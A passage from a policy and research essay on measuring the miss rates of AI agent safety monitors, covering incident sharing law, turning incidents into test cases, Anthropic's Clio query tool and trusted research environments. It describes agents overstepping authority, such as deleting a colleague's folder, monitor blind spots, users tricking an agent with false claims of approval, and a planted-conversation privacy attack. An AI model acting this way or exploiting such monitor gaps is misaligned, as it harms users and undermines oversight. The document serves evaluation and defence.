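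Congress had not extended the Act again by early December. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not, as Starks reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will not support a long-term renewal without measures that he says would protect free speech. If the Act lapses again, earlier sharing will stay protected, but new sharing will not be protected unless Congress makes another renewal retroactive.

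### When an agent oversteps with no attacker

The Act does not specifically address AI, so whether it covers an agent that overstepped its authority on its own depends on general definitions. Under the U.S. Code, a cybersecurity threat is an action taken with a computer system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" a system or its data, such as by exposing files or making them unavailable. The definition does not mention an attacker or malice. An agent that deletes a colleague's folder, for example, makes the data unavailable without the colleague's authorisation.

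On the other hand, the word "effort" suggests somebody was trying to cause harm. DHS and DOJ read the definition as excluding authorised activity with bad side effects, such as heavy bandwidth use. They also quote a Senate committee report that describes indicators as the techniques and malware of "malicious actors". Their guidance is not legally binding, but a cautious company lawyer would take it seriously, particularly if the user had given the agent access to the folder.

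A company could avoid part of this problem by describing what went wrong with the monitor. The Act defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of software or a procedure that could help defeat a security control, and a vulnerability need not have caused harm. A monitor that blocks unauthorised deletions is plausibly a security control. A blind spot that let a mistake through could also help an attacker who had hijacked the agent, so the company could share it as a vulnerability even if no attacker had used it.

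The Act clearly covers a prompt injection because it involves an attacker. It probably also covers an agent that uses a colleague's login without permission. The hardest case is an agent that uses only the access its user gave it but misreads an ambiguous request. This case matters to test designers because most of the real misses that Anthropic examined depended on what the user had permitted.

Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members share threat intelligence. Daniel thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to update them. Until it does, a company that shares a case with no attacker takes some legal risk.

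### From an incident to a test case

A company can reduce that risk, and the risk to privacy, by sharing a short reconstruction of the incident. Suppose an employee at an accounting firm asks an agent to "free up some space on the shared drive". The agent lists the largest folders and deletes the biggest, which belongs to a colleague. The monitor treats the request as permission and lets the deletion through. The colleague complains the next day, and the firm reports the incident to its AI provider. With the firm's agreement, the provider could turn the incident into a test case as follows:

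1. A reviewer records why the deletion was harmful. The listing showed that the folder belonged to somebody else, and the user had no authority over it.
2. The reviewer cuts the session down to the request, the folder listing and the delete command. The clients' accounts disappear entirely, and the folder, which had a client's name, becomes "archive_03".
3. The provider runs its monitor on the short version several times, since an AI monitor may not give the same verdict each time. If the monitor now blocks the deletion, the cuts have removed whatever caused the mistake, perhaps a long run of earlier deletions that the user had approved. The reviewer then adds an invented equivalent and tries again.
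4. The reviewer writes a harmless twin, identical except that the listing shows the user as the folder's owner.
5. The information-sharing body checks both versions for remaining private details, attaches a handling label and sends them to its members.
6. Each member converts the pair to the format its own agent uses, runs its monitor on both and returns a pass or fail for each, along with the monitor's version.

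The twin exposes monitors that simply block every deletion. It can also reveal design flaws. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode originally did not receive tool results, so its input would not have included the listing and would have been identical for both versions. Such a monitor will misclassify one version if it gives both the same verdict, and adjusting its threshold won't help.

Handling labels for these cases would need a rule, unnecessary for ordinary threat reports, on which cases members may use for training and which are only for testing. The Frontier Model Forum lets members use shared information both to improve their monitors and to evaluate them, but a monitor tuned on a case will probably pass it and may be no better at similar cases. The body could distribute half the cases for training and keep the other half for testing. It could also write several variants of each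 incident, with different tools and wording, and release only some of them. A member that tests its monitor on the withheld variants using its own computers will see them, so the body would need to retire them after use or run the monitor itself.

### What the results measure

A failed case shows that a particular version of a monitor misses a specific harm. Running the same cases on every new version shows whether an old mistake has come back. These results are direct evidence of misses on known harms, but estimating a miss rate from them requires care, because members are most likely to submit cases that their own monitors missed.

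In the invented month, the monitor misses 170 of 1,000 harmful actions. Suppose people notice 30 of those misses, and the company turns them all into test cases. The monitor's failure rate on those cases is 100%, although its true miss rate is 17%. If the company then fixes only those 30 mistakes, the monitor's failure rate on the test cases drops to zero, but its true miss rate is still 14%.

Members could reduce this distortion by also submitting harms that their monitors caught, and by leaving out their own cases when they compare monitors. If a monitor then missed 12 of 60 cases from other members, its miss rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 32%. That interval is valid only if the 60 cases resemble the harms people notice in general, and they may not if most come from one company or one kind of work.

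The test cases cannot provide a false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic because the harmless twins are deliberately difficult. A monitor that blocks a third of them might still flag only 0.4% of ordinary harmless actions. The cases also cover only harms that somebody noticed.

The information-sharing body also cannot calculate any rate that requires a total. Thirty reports could come from a month with 1,000 harmful actions or from one with 100,000, and the body would not know which. NASA warns users of its aviation reports that, because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot show how common a hazard is. At best, the number of genuine reports is a lower bound on the number of incidents.

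Measuring a monitor's coverage also requires traffic totals, because a monitor may pass every test case and still not run on part of the company's traffic. Incident reports can occasionally reveal such a gap, but not how large it is.

### Why companies hold back reports

Some harmful actions drop out at every stage before they can become test cases. Of the 30 misses that people notice in the invented month, perhaps 20 reach the provider, and its lawyers approve 10 for sharing. Those 10 are unlikely to be typical, because people notice when a database disappears but may never learn that an agent copied a file to the wrong place.

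The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, and that companies will share less if taking part in a forum triggers a duty to report to regulators. Experts raised similar concerns with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to Bureaucracy Times, the office's November 2026 report identifies uncertainty over liability as a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

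People in the field disagree about how much the 2015 Act matters. In November, 35 business groups told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. He supports renewing the Act, so his admission that existing members have mostly carried on seems credible. But the AI bodies are new, so by his reasoning the uncertainty may deter them.

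SAFE's backers are more optimistic. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. The executive spoke early in the consultation, before any company had to report an embarrassing incident within four business days. On 12 November, a federal AI task force discussed ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

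Underreporting also makes the number of reports a bad way to compare companies. A company that searches its traffic carefully will find and report more misses than one that waits for complaints, even if the first company's monitor is better.

### How researchers can take part

Outside researchers usually cannot see what members share. The Frontier Model Forum plans to include non-members, but will start with other AI companies. SAFE would be more open, since its draft invites independent researchers to participate and suggests publishing reusable tests and detection rules where appropriate.

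Researchers could offer test cases of their own. They could start with Lim and Neo's continuations of public sessions and the severe cases that Transluce found in SWE-chat, because neither requires access to private traffic. In return, researchers could ask how many members' monitors missed each case, but not which ones. Members may accept that more readily than a published ranking. The researchers would have to trust each member's results unless the body ran the tests itself.

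Publishing the test cases would let anyone check them but would also show attackers what the monitors miss. Security researchers deal with this problem by giving a company time to fix a vulnerability before they describe it publicly, and a sector body could likewise give developers time to fix their monitors before it publishes the cases. It would also have to write new cases, since developers could train their monitors on the published ones.

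Even a small collection of cases would be useful. In the invented month, reviewers would have to read about 586,000 randomly chosen actions to find ten misses, but five companies could supply ten by sharing two each. Researchers could also use those cases as models for the harmful actions they plant in larger studies.

Test cases can also provide evidence from business customers, whose contracts make their transcripts especially hard to study. A deployer that would never release a month of sessions might approve a three-step reconstruction containing none of its data, because its lawyers can read it in a few minutes.

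## Querying company-held conversations without reading them

Shared incidents don't include the totals needed to calculate a rate. The provider has those totals, and it can let researchers query its stored conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic has given outsiders access to a system of this kind, Anthropic Insights, which was called Clio until recently.

### From a question to a count

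Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the design, which works roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations. A yes-or-no question can narrow the sample, for instance to conversations about an election.
2. The researcher writes questions, such as "What task is the user working on?", and a Claude model answers each one for every conversation. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Ordinary software answers questions that need no judgement, such as how many messages the user sent.
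3. The system counts the multiple-choice and numerical answers. It converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are similar.
4. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger Claude model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group, along with similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Another model scores each description for privacy, and the system removes those that fail.
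6. The researcher receives the descriptions, the counts and some cross-tabulations, which count conversations by their answers to two questions at once.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them under the right topic, and did the same for 84% of the chats in another set about harmful subjects. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, a model found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

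The tool also works on agent sessions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and compares some of the model's answers with automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code. But logs can't show whether the user wanted a change, so they wouldn't provide a check on the most important judgements in a monitor study.

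### The 2026 pilot

Three outside groups used the tool for their own research in 2026, though none of them tested a monitor. Anthropic (2026) believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. A Stanford lab studied how people divide work with AI, an Oxford lab is studying how people feel while using it, and METR is estimating how much time coding agents save.

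Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on the Claude.ai website, while METR studied Claude Code sessions from users who had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The pilot included only users on Free, Pro or Max plans. It excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and so most of the business traffic that would be useful for a study of monitors.

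Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the procedure. Each research team proposed its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped phrase them in a form the tool could run. The teams then practised on WildChat, where they could read the conversations behind the answers. After Anthropic's legal and privacy teams approved the final questions, Anthropic ran them on Claude traffic at its own expense. Its staff read every group description before releasing the results, and the researchers had about 60 days to analyse them.

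The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could otherwise publish whatever they found. Anthropic asked for corrections to how the draft papers described the tool.

These terms protect researchers well against a company that merely dislikes their conclusions. They would be less reliable in a monitor study, because Anthropic could argue that its monitor's weaknesses are confidential or that publishing them would help people break its rules. Both sides should agree in the contract, before the study starts, that the researchers may publish error rates.

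Anthropic redacted or removed a small share of the groups formed from open-ended answers:

| Study | Share of groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures exclude one question, which Anthropic removed because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic has published the outputs exactly as the researchers received them, so others can reanalyse the results.

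### Imperial's privacy audit

Before publishing, Anthropic gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the same group descriptions it planned to release and asked the lab to try to identify people from them. Anthropic did not hire an auditor to read the conversations.

Anthropic also gave the lab a threat model, a document that sets out which harms the release must prevent and what an attacker might know. The harms it covers are linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about someone, exposing members of a small group, and revealing an organisation's private plans. The attacker it assumes resembles the UK regulator's "motivated intruder", but has the most capable AI models and full knowledge of the method. Anthropic assesses each release against the three criteria in the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymity.

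The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. It could not identify any user or produce any of the listed harms, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description kept phrases specific to that tool. Many unrelated people use the project, so the link did not expose anyone, and Anthropic kept the group in the release.

Anthropic nevertheless plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the lab's linking method on future releases itself. Higher minimums make sense for privacy but would hurt a monitor study, because the harms a monitor misses are rare and would form small groups.

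In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that the audit left out an important attack. An attacker who already knows a little about a target could plant conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to draw private details into the group's description. They tested this on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with WildChat conversations. With Claude models and 1,000 background conversations, the attack revealed the target's disease in up to 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from what the attacker already knew. With 100,000 conversations, a version that guessed only when confident gave an answer for 2% of targets, but was right each time.

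Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the sampling dates only after a study, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance.

In their experiment, the target's chat was always in the sample. A real attacker could not guarantee that, so the risk to any one user is probably small. But they also found that Clio's privacy-scoring step passed all 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. That makes the human review more important than the tool's original design suggests. It also means that even a competent audit of finished outputs cannot establish whether the tool protects users' privacy.

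### Comparing flags with a separate judgement of harm

Anthropic has used the tool internally to look for errors in its content classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71. Where the two disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless requests for help with a CV or missed translations of sexually explicit text.

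Group averages can hide errors, though. If a monitor flags 5% of the sessions in a group and a judge finds harm in 5%, the two agree on average even if they picked entirely different sessions. A monitor study should therefore cross-tabulate the flag and the judgement for each session. It could work like this:

1. Software records from the logs whether the monitor flagged something in the session, checked it without flagging anything, or never ran.
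2. Anthropic removes the monitor's messages from the transcript, since they would reveal its verdict to the judge.
3. A model that is not part of the monitor judges whether the agent attempted anything the user had not authorised. It can answer "no" or "cannot tell". The question concerns attempts because a blocked action never runs.
4. For sessions where the flag and the judgement disagree, the model describes the action and what the user had said about it.
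5. The researchers receive the cross-tabulation and the grouped descriptions, broken down by type of work and month.

A sample as large as METR's might be big enough. Anthropic reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, with around ten actions per turn. At that rate, 250,000 sessions would contain very roughly 10 million actions, as many as in the hypothetical month with 1,000 harmful actions and 170 misses.

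The tool counts sessions, however, so its results are less accurate when sessions are long. If each session had 40 actions and the false-alarm rate were 0.4% per action, about 15% of harmless sessions would contain at least one flag. Some sessions with a missed harm would also contain a false alarm and so count as caught. If each harmful action occurred in a different session, a true miss rate of 17% would appear to be 14.5%.

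The judge's mistakes would matter far more. The table assumes that the judge labels every harmful session correctly but also labels some harmless ones as harmful.

| Harmless sessions wrongly labelled harmful | Flagged sessions labelled harmful | Unflagged sessions labelled harmful | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 855 | 145 | 14.5% |
| 0.1% | 892 | 357 | 29% |
| 1% | 1,224 | 2,266 | 65% |

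Outsiders who saw only the counts could not tell a poor judge from a poor monitor.

### Nobody outside can check a single case

Researchers using Anthropic Insights cannot read the sessions that the judge labelled harmful, as they could with access to transcripts. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), shows how little they can do instead. The team tested each question on ten WildChat conversations that they had labelled by hand. The model's answers matched their labels 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote the questions until every answer matched.

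Ten correct answers out of ten are consistent with a true accuracy as low as 69%, and the same ten conversations had guided the rewriting. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels on Claude data. Unchecked labels matter less for their broad findings, such as friction in about half of conversations, than they would for measuring what a monitor misses.

Anthropic's staff could check the sessions themselves. A small number of them may read conversations for purposes such as auditing safety infrastructure, and for the original Clio paper staff compared 200 conversations with the model's summaries. In the worst case in the table, they would have to read 2,266 unflagged sessions, which would take about 190 hours at five minutes each. The company would be evaluating its own monitor, but the researchers could write the labelling rules and would learn how many of the apparent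 misses were real. The check would still not count harms that both the monitor and the judge missed.

#### Questions that exaggerate harm

If a question requires an answer for every conversation, the model will supply one. Anthropic warns that a model asked to critique a conversation in which Claude behaved well will find something to criticise. The group descriptions can exaggerate further, because the instructions for writing them slightly favour clear descriptions of harm. A correct answer given without hedging may end up under "overconfidence", and in a monitor study, an agent that deleted its own temporary files might end up under "unauthorised deletion".

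Anthropic suggests allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or asking the question only about conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. A monitor study should allow the "nothing notable" answer, because asking only about sessions that the monitor flagged would exclude every session it missed.

The sizes of open-ended groups are also unreliable, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using the open-ended groups only to see what each category contains. OpenAI's comparable system, as Annamalai and colleagues describe it, uses fixed labels throughout and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Such a system would give a monitor study steadier counts but fewer clues about why the monitor failed.

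#### Wording that worked on WildChat

Anthropic's researchers refine their questions on real traffic over several weeks. Outsiders couldn't do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, where casual and creative use is less common.

The mismatch would be worse for a monitor study because WildChat contains hardly any agent actions. SWE-chat's public coding sessions would be better for rehearsal, especially with some of Lim and Neo's staged harms mixed in. Anthropic could also run those labelled sessions through the judge alongside the private ones. The researchers would then know how often the judge errs on public sessions with the final wording, though its error rates on private sessions might differ.

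### The groups that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic shared most of the groups that described misuse. It withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards rather than what they were trying to do. It says it wants to be open about misuse without enabling it. Shao and colleagues describe the removed material more broadly, as conversations that broke the company's usage policies.

Monitor testers most need to see methods of getting past safeguards. Suppose one group consisted of users who persuaded an agent that an administrator had already approved a deletion. The group's description would show researchers a weakness in the monitor and how to write a test for it, but it would also show attackers what to try.

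Anthropic's reason for withholding the descriptions is a good one for public data, and everything the researchers received in this pilot became public. It is less convincing for researchers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic could show them the descriptions and publish only the number of sessions in each group, at least until it has fixed the weakness.

The 2.96% withheld in METR's study is about 7,400 sessions, more than forty times the 170 misses in the example. Redactions on that scale could in principle hide every miss. They should hide few of the cases in which a helpful agent went too far, because no user was trying to get around anything. They would distort the measured miss rate most for deliberate attacks.

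### The five measurements

| Measurement | Could a query system measure it? |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Yes, for the products and plans included |
| Miss rate on known harms | Yes, if the provider can mark sessions with confirmed harms |
| Miss rate on all harms | Only roughly, and only if staff check the judge's labels |
| Coverage | Yes, if the logs don't depend on the monitor |
| Variation | Yes for false alarms and coverage, but rarely for misses |

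Coverage is the easiest to measure, since software can count the sessions in which the monitor never ran. The false-alarm rate is nearly as easy to estimate if software also counts actions and flags. In the invented month, dividing flags by actions gives 0.41%, very close to the true rate of 0.40%, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. The grouped descriptions would also show which kinds of harmless work the monitor keeps interrupting.

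To test the monitor on known harms, Anthropic could mark the sessions in which a user complained or an investigator confirmed the damage, and count how many the monitor had flagged. A single total might be large enough to release, but splitting it by product would soon produce counts below the minimum size. When categories are fixed, researchers can sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtraction, which Anthropic accepts as long as it doesn't expose anyone.

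A single study can make comparisons over time. METR's sample spans the release of a new Claude model so that METR can compare sessions before and after, and a monitor study could do the same around an update to the monitor. Tracking a monitor for longer would require repeated studies. The pilot took about six months from the first partnerships to publication, and Anthropic calls it slow and resource-intensive. Meanwhile, the default model for auto mode's classifier has already changed at least once this year.

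## Testing a monitor inside a trusted research environment

In a trusted research environment, a few approved people can read a session to find out whether a monitor's apparent miss is real, which researchers who use Anthropic Insights cannot do. Only checked results may leave the environment. Statistics offices and health services have long used these environments to let researchers study tax, census and hospital records. There seems to be no published test of an agent monitor in one, but a British team has tested eight companies' medical AI systems this way, and much of its method would apply to agent monitors.

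### The Five Safes

Environments across the UK follow a framework called the Five Safes, which the Office for National Statistics developed, as Health Data Research UK's *Trusted Research* (2020) notes. It consists of five questions about any proposed use of data, listed in *The Five Safes*. For a monitor test, they might work out as follows:

- Safe projects: is the use lawful, ethical and sensible? Measuring how many harmful actions a monitor misses should qualify. Studying how a rival's customers write software should not.
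- Safe people: can the host trust the researchers? They would need training, and none of them should work for a competitor of the provider or its customers.
- Safe data: how much do the data themselves reveal? Removing account names and live passwords helps, but many sessions will still point to someone.
- Safe settings: does the facility prevent misuse and mistakes? It would have no internet connection, no way to copy files out and a log of what each person does.
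- Safe outputs: could the results identify anyone?

Data owners weigh the answers together. *Using the Five Safes* gives the example of a public file, which anyone may download for any purpose, so the only protection is to make the data itself safe. An environment that controls its users and outputs can hold much riskier data. That suits agent transcripts, which are hard to anonymise without spoiling the test.

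The framework also helped shape the research provisions of the UK's Digital Economy Act, according to *What is the Five Safes framework?*. The Act requires accreditation for the researchers, the project and the facility. But these provisions concern data held by public authorities, so an organisation hosting an AI company's transcripts would have to write similar rules into its contracts.

### Reading records or sending code

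In the usual kind of trusted research environment, researchers log in remotely and look at individual records. At the University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC), for example, researchers see health records with codes in place of names, and staff review all results before release, according to HIC's *The Five Safes Framework for Trusted Research Environments (TREs)*.

OpenSAFELY, which analyses the records of family doctors' patients in England, keeps researchers further away. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind it, describes the procedure:

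1. Researchers write their code on their own computers and test it on randomly generated dummy records.
2. They publish the code on GitHub and submit it.
3. OpenSAFELY runs the code on the real records, inside the data centres that already hold them. A public website lists every job, who requested it and when.
4. The researchers view the resulting tables and graphs in a secure viewer called Airlock.
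5. If they want to take any of these results out, at least two trained people check them first.

The Bennett Institute chose this design because it doesn't think replacing names with codes protects patients well enough. The public log also lets anyone check whether a team ran twenty versions of an analysis and published only the most flattering one.

For a monitor test, sending code would be enough to measure anything software can count, such as flags per product or sessions where the monitor never ran. SWE-chat's public coding sessions would make better dummy data than random text. A person would still have to read the folder listing to judge whether a deletion was harmful. OpenSAFELY offers no model for that because it excludes doctors' written notes, letters and images, according to Clifton Rise Family Practice's notice to patients, *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*. A monitor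 test would probably combine the two designs, with most researchers sending code and a small cleared team reading a sample.

### Eight eye-screening systems in one hospital

People with diabetes in England have their retinas photographed regularly, and up to three trained graders check the images for damage that could cause sight loss. *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of commercial software for this job on 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits.

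The team, which had no commercial ties to the companies, built an environment at the hospital trust that already held the images. It sent each company images from 1,000 old visits for testing, and the company then packaged its software to run on the hospital's server without an internet connection. The team ran the packaged software on the same images in the hospital and checked whether its outputs matched the company's own. In the main test, the software could not read the graders' verdicts, and the companies had no access to the environment.

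Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare* reports that the weakest system detected 83.7% of the disease that might need treatment and the best detected 98.7%. The weakest missed about twelve times as many cases as the best, though all eight systems had the certification needed to sell in Europe. Buyers could hardly have learned of this gap from each company's tests on its own data.

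However, only eight of 25 eligible companies took part, and one reason companies withdrew was doubt that their software would do well on these images. A voluntary test of agent monitors would probably lose its weakest candidates for the same reason.

The hospital also had two advantages that an AI company lacks. Graders had already labelled every visit as part of normal care, and about one visit in eight showed disease that needed a referral. Fajtl and colleagues chose their sample size so that each of the three main ethnic groups would include at least about 300 cases of the most serious disease. If 1 in 10,000 actions were harmful, a company would need 3 million actions from a single product to find 300 harmful ones.

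### A monitor test from application to release

Researchers would need a random sample of 2.2 million actions to measure the miss rate in the invented month to within about five percentage points. They could expect about 220 of these actions to be harmful, of which the monitor would have caught 183 and missed 37.

1. The researchers apply with a protocol that defines harm, describes the sample and lists the tables they want to publish. A panel decides. For OpenSAFELY, the doctors' union and the family doctors' professional college review applications, and a panel for agent traffic could include deployers and consumer groups.
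2. The provider copies the sampled sessions into the environment. It replaces account names with consistent false ones and swaps out live passwords, which would otherwise make the sample worth stealing.
3. The provider installs a sealed copy of the monitor. Researchers can skip this step if they only want to test the version that ran at the time, because the logs contain its verdicts. They need a copy to test a newer version or to compare several companies' monitors on the same traffic.
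4. An AI judge reads the unflagged actions and picks out suspicious ones. If it wrongly selects 0.1% of the harmless actions, that makes about 2,200. Cleared reviewers read these and all 9,000 or so flagged actions, without knowing what the monitor decided.
5. Software matches the reviewers' labels to the monitor's verdicts and calculates the rates.
6. Output checkers examine the tables and release those that pass.

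If two people spent five minutes each on every action in step 4, the labelling would take close to 1,900 hours, or about a year of one person's working time. Reading actions at random would take far longer, but the reviewers would see only the misses that the judge picked out. The team could estimate how many misses the judge overlooked by mixing planted cases into the judge's input.

A trial run like the hospital's is worth doing here, with public coding sessions in place of old images. An AI monitor's verdicts can vary between runs, so the two sides should run it several times and compare how often it flags each action.

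### Bringing a large model inside

The monitor in this test may be one of the provider's large models, which few research environments could run today. *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025), from the UK's Department for Business and Trade, describes the same problem on a much smaller scale. Some of the department's teams had run open models on ordinary processors, but the more powerful models needed graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work.

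If the monitor took one second per action on one machine, 2.2 million actions would take 25 days, and the judge would need about another 25. Using more machines would shorten this. The slowest eye-screening system would have needed 105 days, but Fajtl and colleagues cut that to 15 by running several copies at once.

The monitor also has to work without calling outside services, because any outgoing connection could also leak private text. Several of the eye-screening companies struggled to make cloud software run offline and needed repeated fixes. An agent monitor may well be harder to move into the environment, since it normally runs on the provider's own servers alongside other systems, such as auto mode's separate probe for injected instructions.

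#### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the risks of giving outsiders access to the weights. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, cites the case of LLaMA, a model that Meta shared with approved researchers in 2023 and whose weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

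Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when evaluators can read the weights and medium when they can only send queries and see the answers. A monitor test needs only query access. Researchers could submit the approved actions and receive verdicts, but they could not read the monitor's weights or submit thousands of variations to find what it misses.

The report also recommends environments that allow no exports, hardware enclaves that protect the weights while the model runs, logged sessions, vetted staff and credentials that expire automatically. The recommendations draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The ratings are judgements, which the report calls indicative. The report covers access to models but not to users' traffic, and a monitor test has to protect both. Most of the controls would work for either.

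Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to the most capable models. Each provider and host would have to negotiate their own terms, which would slow the first few studies.

#### Environments that refuse AI models

A host's rules may forbid the test. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) holds data from long-term studies of people, linked to their health and other records. In December 2025, it let researchers apply to bring AI models in but not to take them out. By 21 May 2026, it had barred trained models, their weights and related training materials from entering "under any circumstances", although the policy remains under review. Researchers who want to add AI to an approved project need fresh ethical approval and ultimately a new application.

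UK LLC would not hold coding sessions anyway, because it accepts no free text that could include personal details. But its example still shows how a careful host can respond to AI, and that this response can change even between a study's application and its start.

Genomics England, which gives researchers access to patients' genomes, has rules that would suit a monitor test much better. Its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows researchers to import a trained model once staff have reviewed it, and to export statistics from testing it if these pass the usual checks. Researchers may not export trained models, but a monitor test doesn't require that.

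HIC in Dundee also admits models but asks for more evidence. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* requires a suitable licence, a malware scan, and evidence that the model was trained only on data that HIC may host. A provider could easily supply the licence but would struggle to provide the evidence about training data, which for a large language model includes much of the public web and often material the provider won't discuss. A host for monitor tests would need to drop the training-data requirement or accept a model that stays sealed and that the provider deletes afterwards.

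### What output rules do to small numbers

Output checkers look for tables that reveal something about a person. The course material from Safe Researcher Training (2025) lists three things to check in a table of counts: low counts, differencing (subtracting one table from another to expose a few people) and class disclosure (showing that everyone in a group has something in common). For example, a table showing that every harmful action at one law firm involved client files would reveal something about each user concerned, however many there were.

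OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* tells researchers to remove any count of seven or fewer and round the rest to the nearest five. In Anthropic's test of auto mode on 52 real harms, rounding would turn about nine misses into 10 out of 50, raising the reported miss rate from 17% to 20%. That distortion is small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

Suppressing small counts does more damage. If the 220 harmful actions in the sample came equally from five products, each product would have about seven misses. OpenSAFELY's rule would remove roughly half of these counts. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* sets the limit at ten people and would remove about four in five. It also treats zero as a low number, so researchers could not report finding no misses.

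UK LLC's rule applies to the number of people, not the number of misses, and a few users may account for many misses, as one user did for Transluce's severe cases. If the 37 misses came from only six users, even the total could not be released from the environment.

These limits seem too strict for some tables in a monitor study. Nobody could work out whose files were lost from a report that a monitor missed four deletions in a coding product with 500,000 users. OpenSAFELY allows rare exceptions where a number is important and the risk is very low, and a new host could write similar exceptions into its rules from the start. The host should be stricter with tables about individual deployers. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy* bars results that could identify a single doctors' practice, and a company whose agents leaked its customers' files has at least as much reason to want that protection.

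### Why the missed cases stay inside

The most useful output of a monitor test is the text of the cases the monitor missed. A table may show that 37 harmful actions got through, but a developer needs to see what the user said and what the agent did in response. Outsiders would also want to see a few examples before they believed the table.

Trusted research environments have little experience releasing text. *Qualidata in Secure Data Facilities?* explains that they have not offered sensitive interviews and similar material, mainly because there is no agreed way to check the results. On a guidance site for output checkers, the *Qualitative Data* page is marked "largely blank". It lists some suggestions from the US Census Bureau, including removing names, places, dates and all other proper nouns, and releasing quotations only if they contain nothing unique.

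A missed case can rarely meet that standard and still make sense. If an agent deleted a folder called "Hartley probate" after its user asked it to clear out old files, the folder's name would identify a client, but it would also be part of the evidence that the folder wasn't the user's to delete.

UWE Bristol's *What are the output disclosure control issues associated with qualitative data?* suggests asking which part of the data is valuable for research. In a video of an interview, for example, body language may matter more than words, so a checker could remove the words and keep the picture. When a monitor misses a case, the valuable part is usually how the request, the ownership of the files and the command relate to one another. Reviewers could therefore rewrite everything else, much as a company would when turning an incident into a test case, and release the new version only if the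 monitor misses it too. A checker who has read the original could then look for details that remain in the rewrite.

Rewriting takes time and may fail for long sessions, so most misses would leave the environment only as counts per category. Categories might include "treated an earlier approval as covering a new action" or "edited a file that the monitor does not check". The protocol should define most categories before anyone reads the data, but allow for unexpected ones.

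Readers would still have to trust the people who did the labelling. A second team, chosen independently of the first, could enter the environment, relabel a random sample of the apparent misses and publish how often it agreed with the first team. This would give readers more assurance about the raw data than most scientific papers do. If the second team agreed on 54 of 60, the true agreement rate would be between about 80% and 95%.

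The provider doesn't need the text to leave the environment, because it already holds the original sessions. The environment could send the provider a list of session codes, and the provider could look at the failures itself, subject to what its users and customers have agreed.

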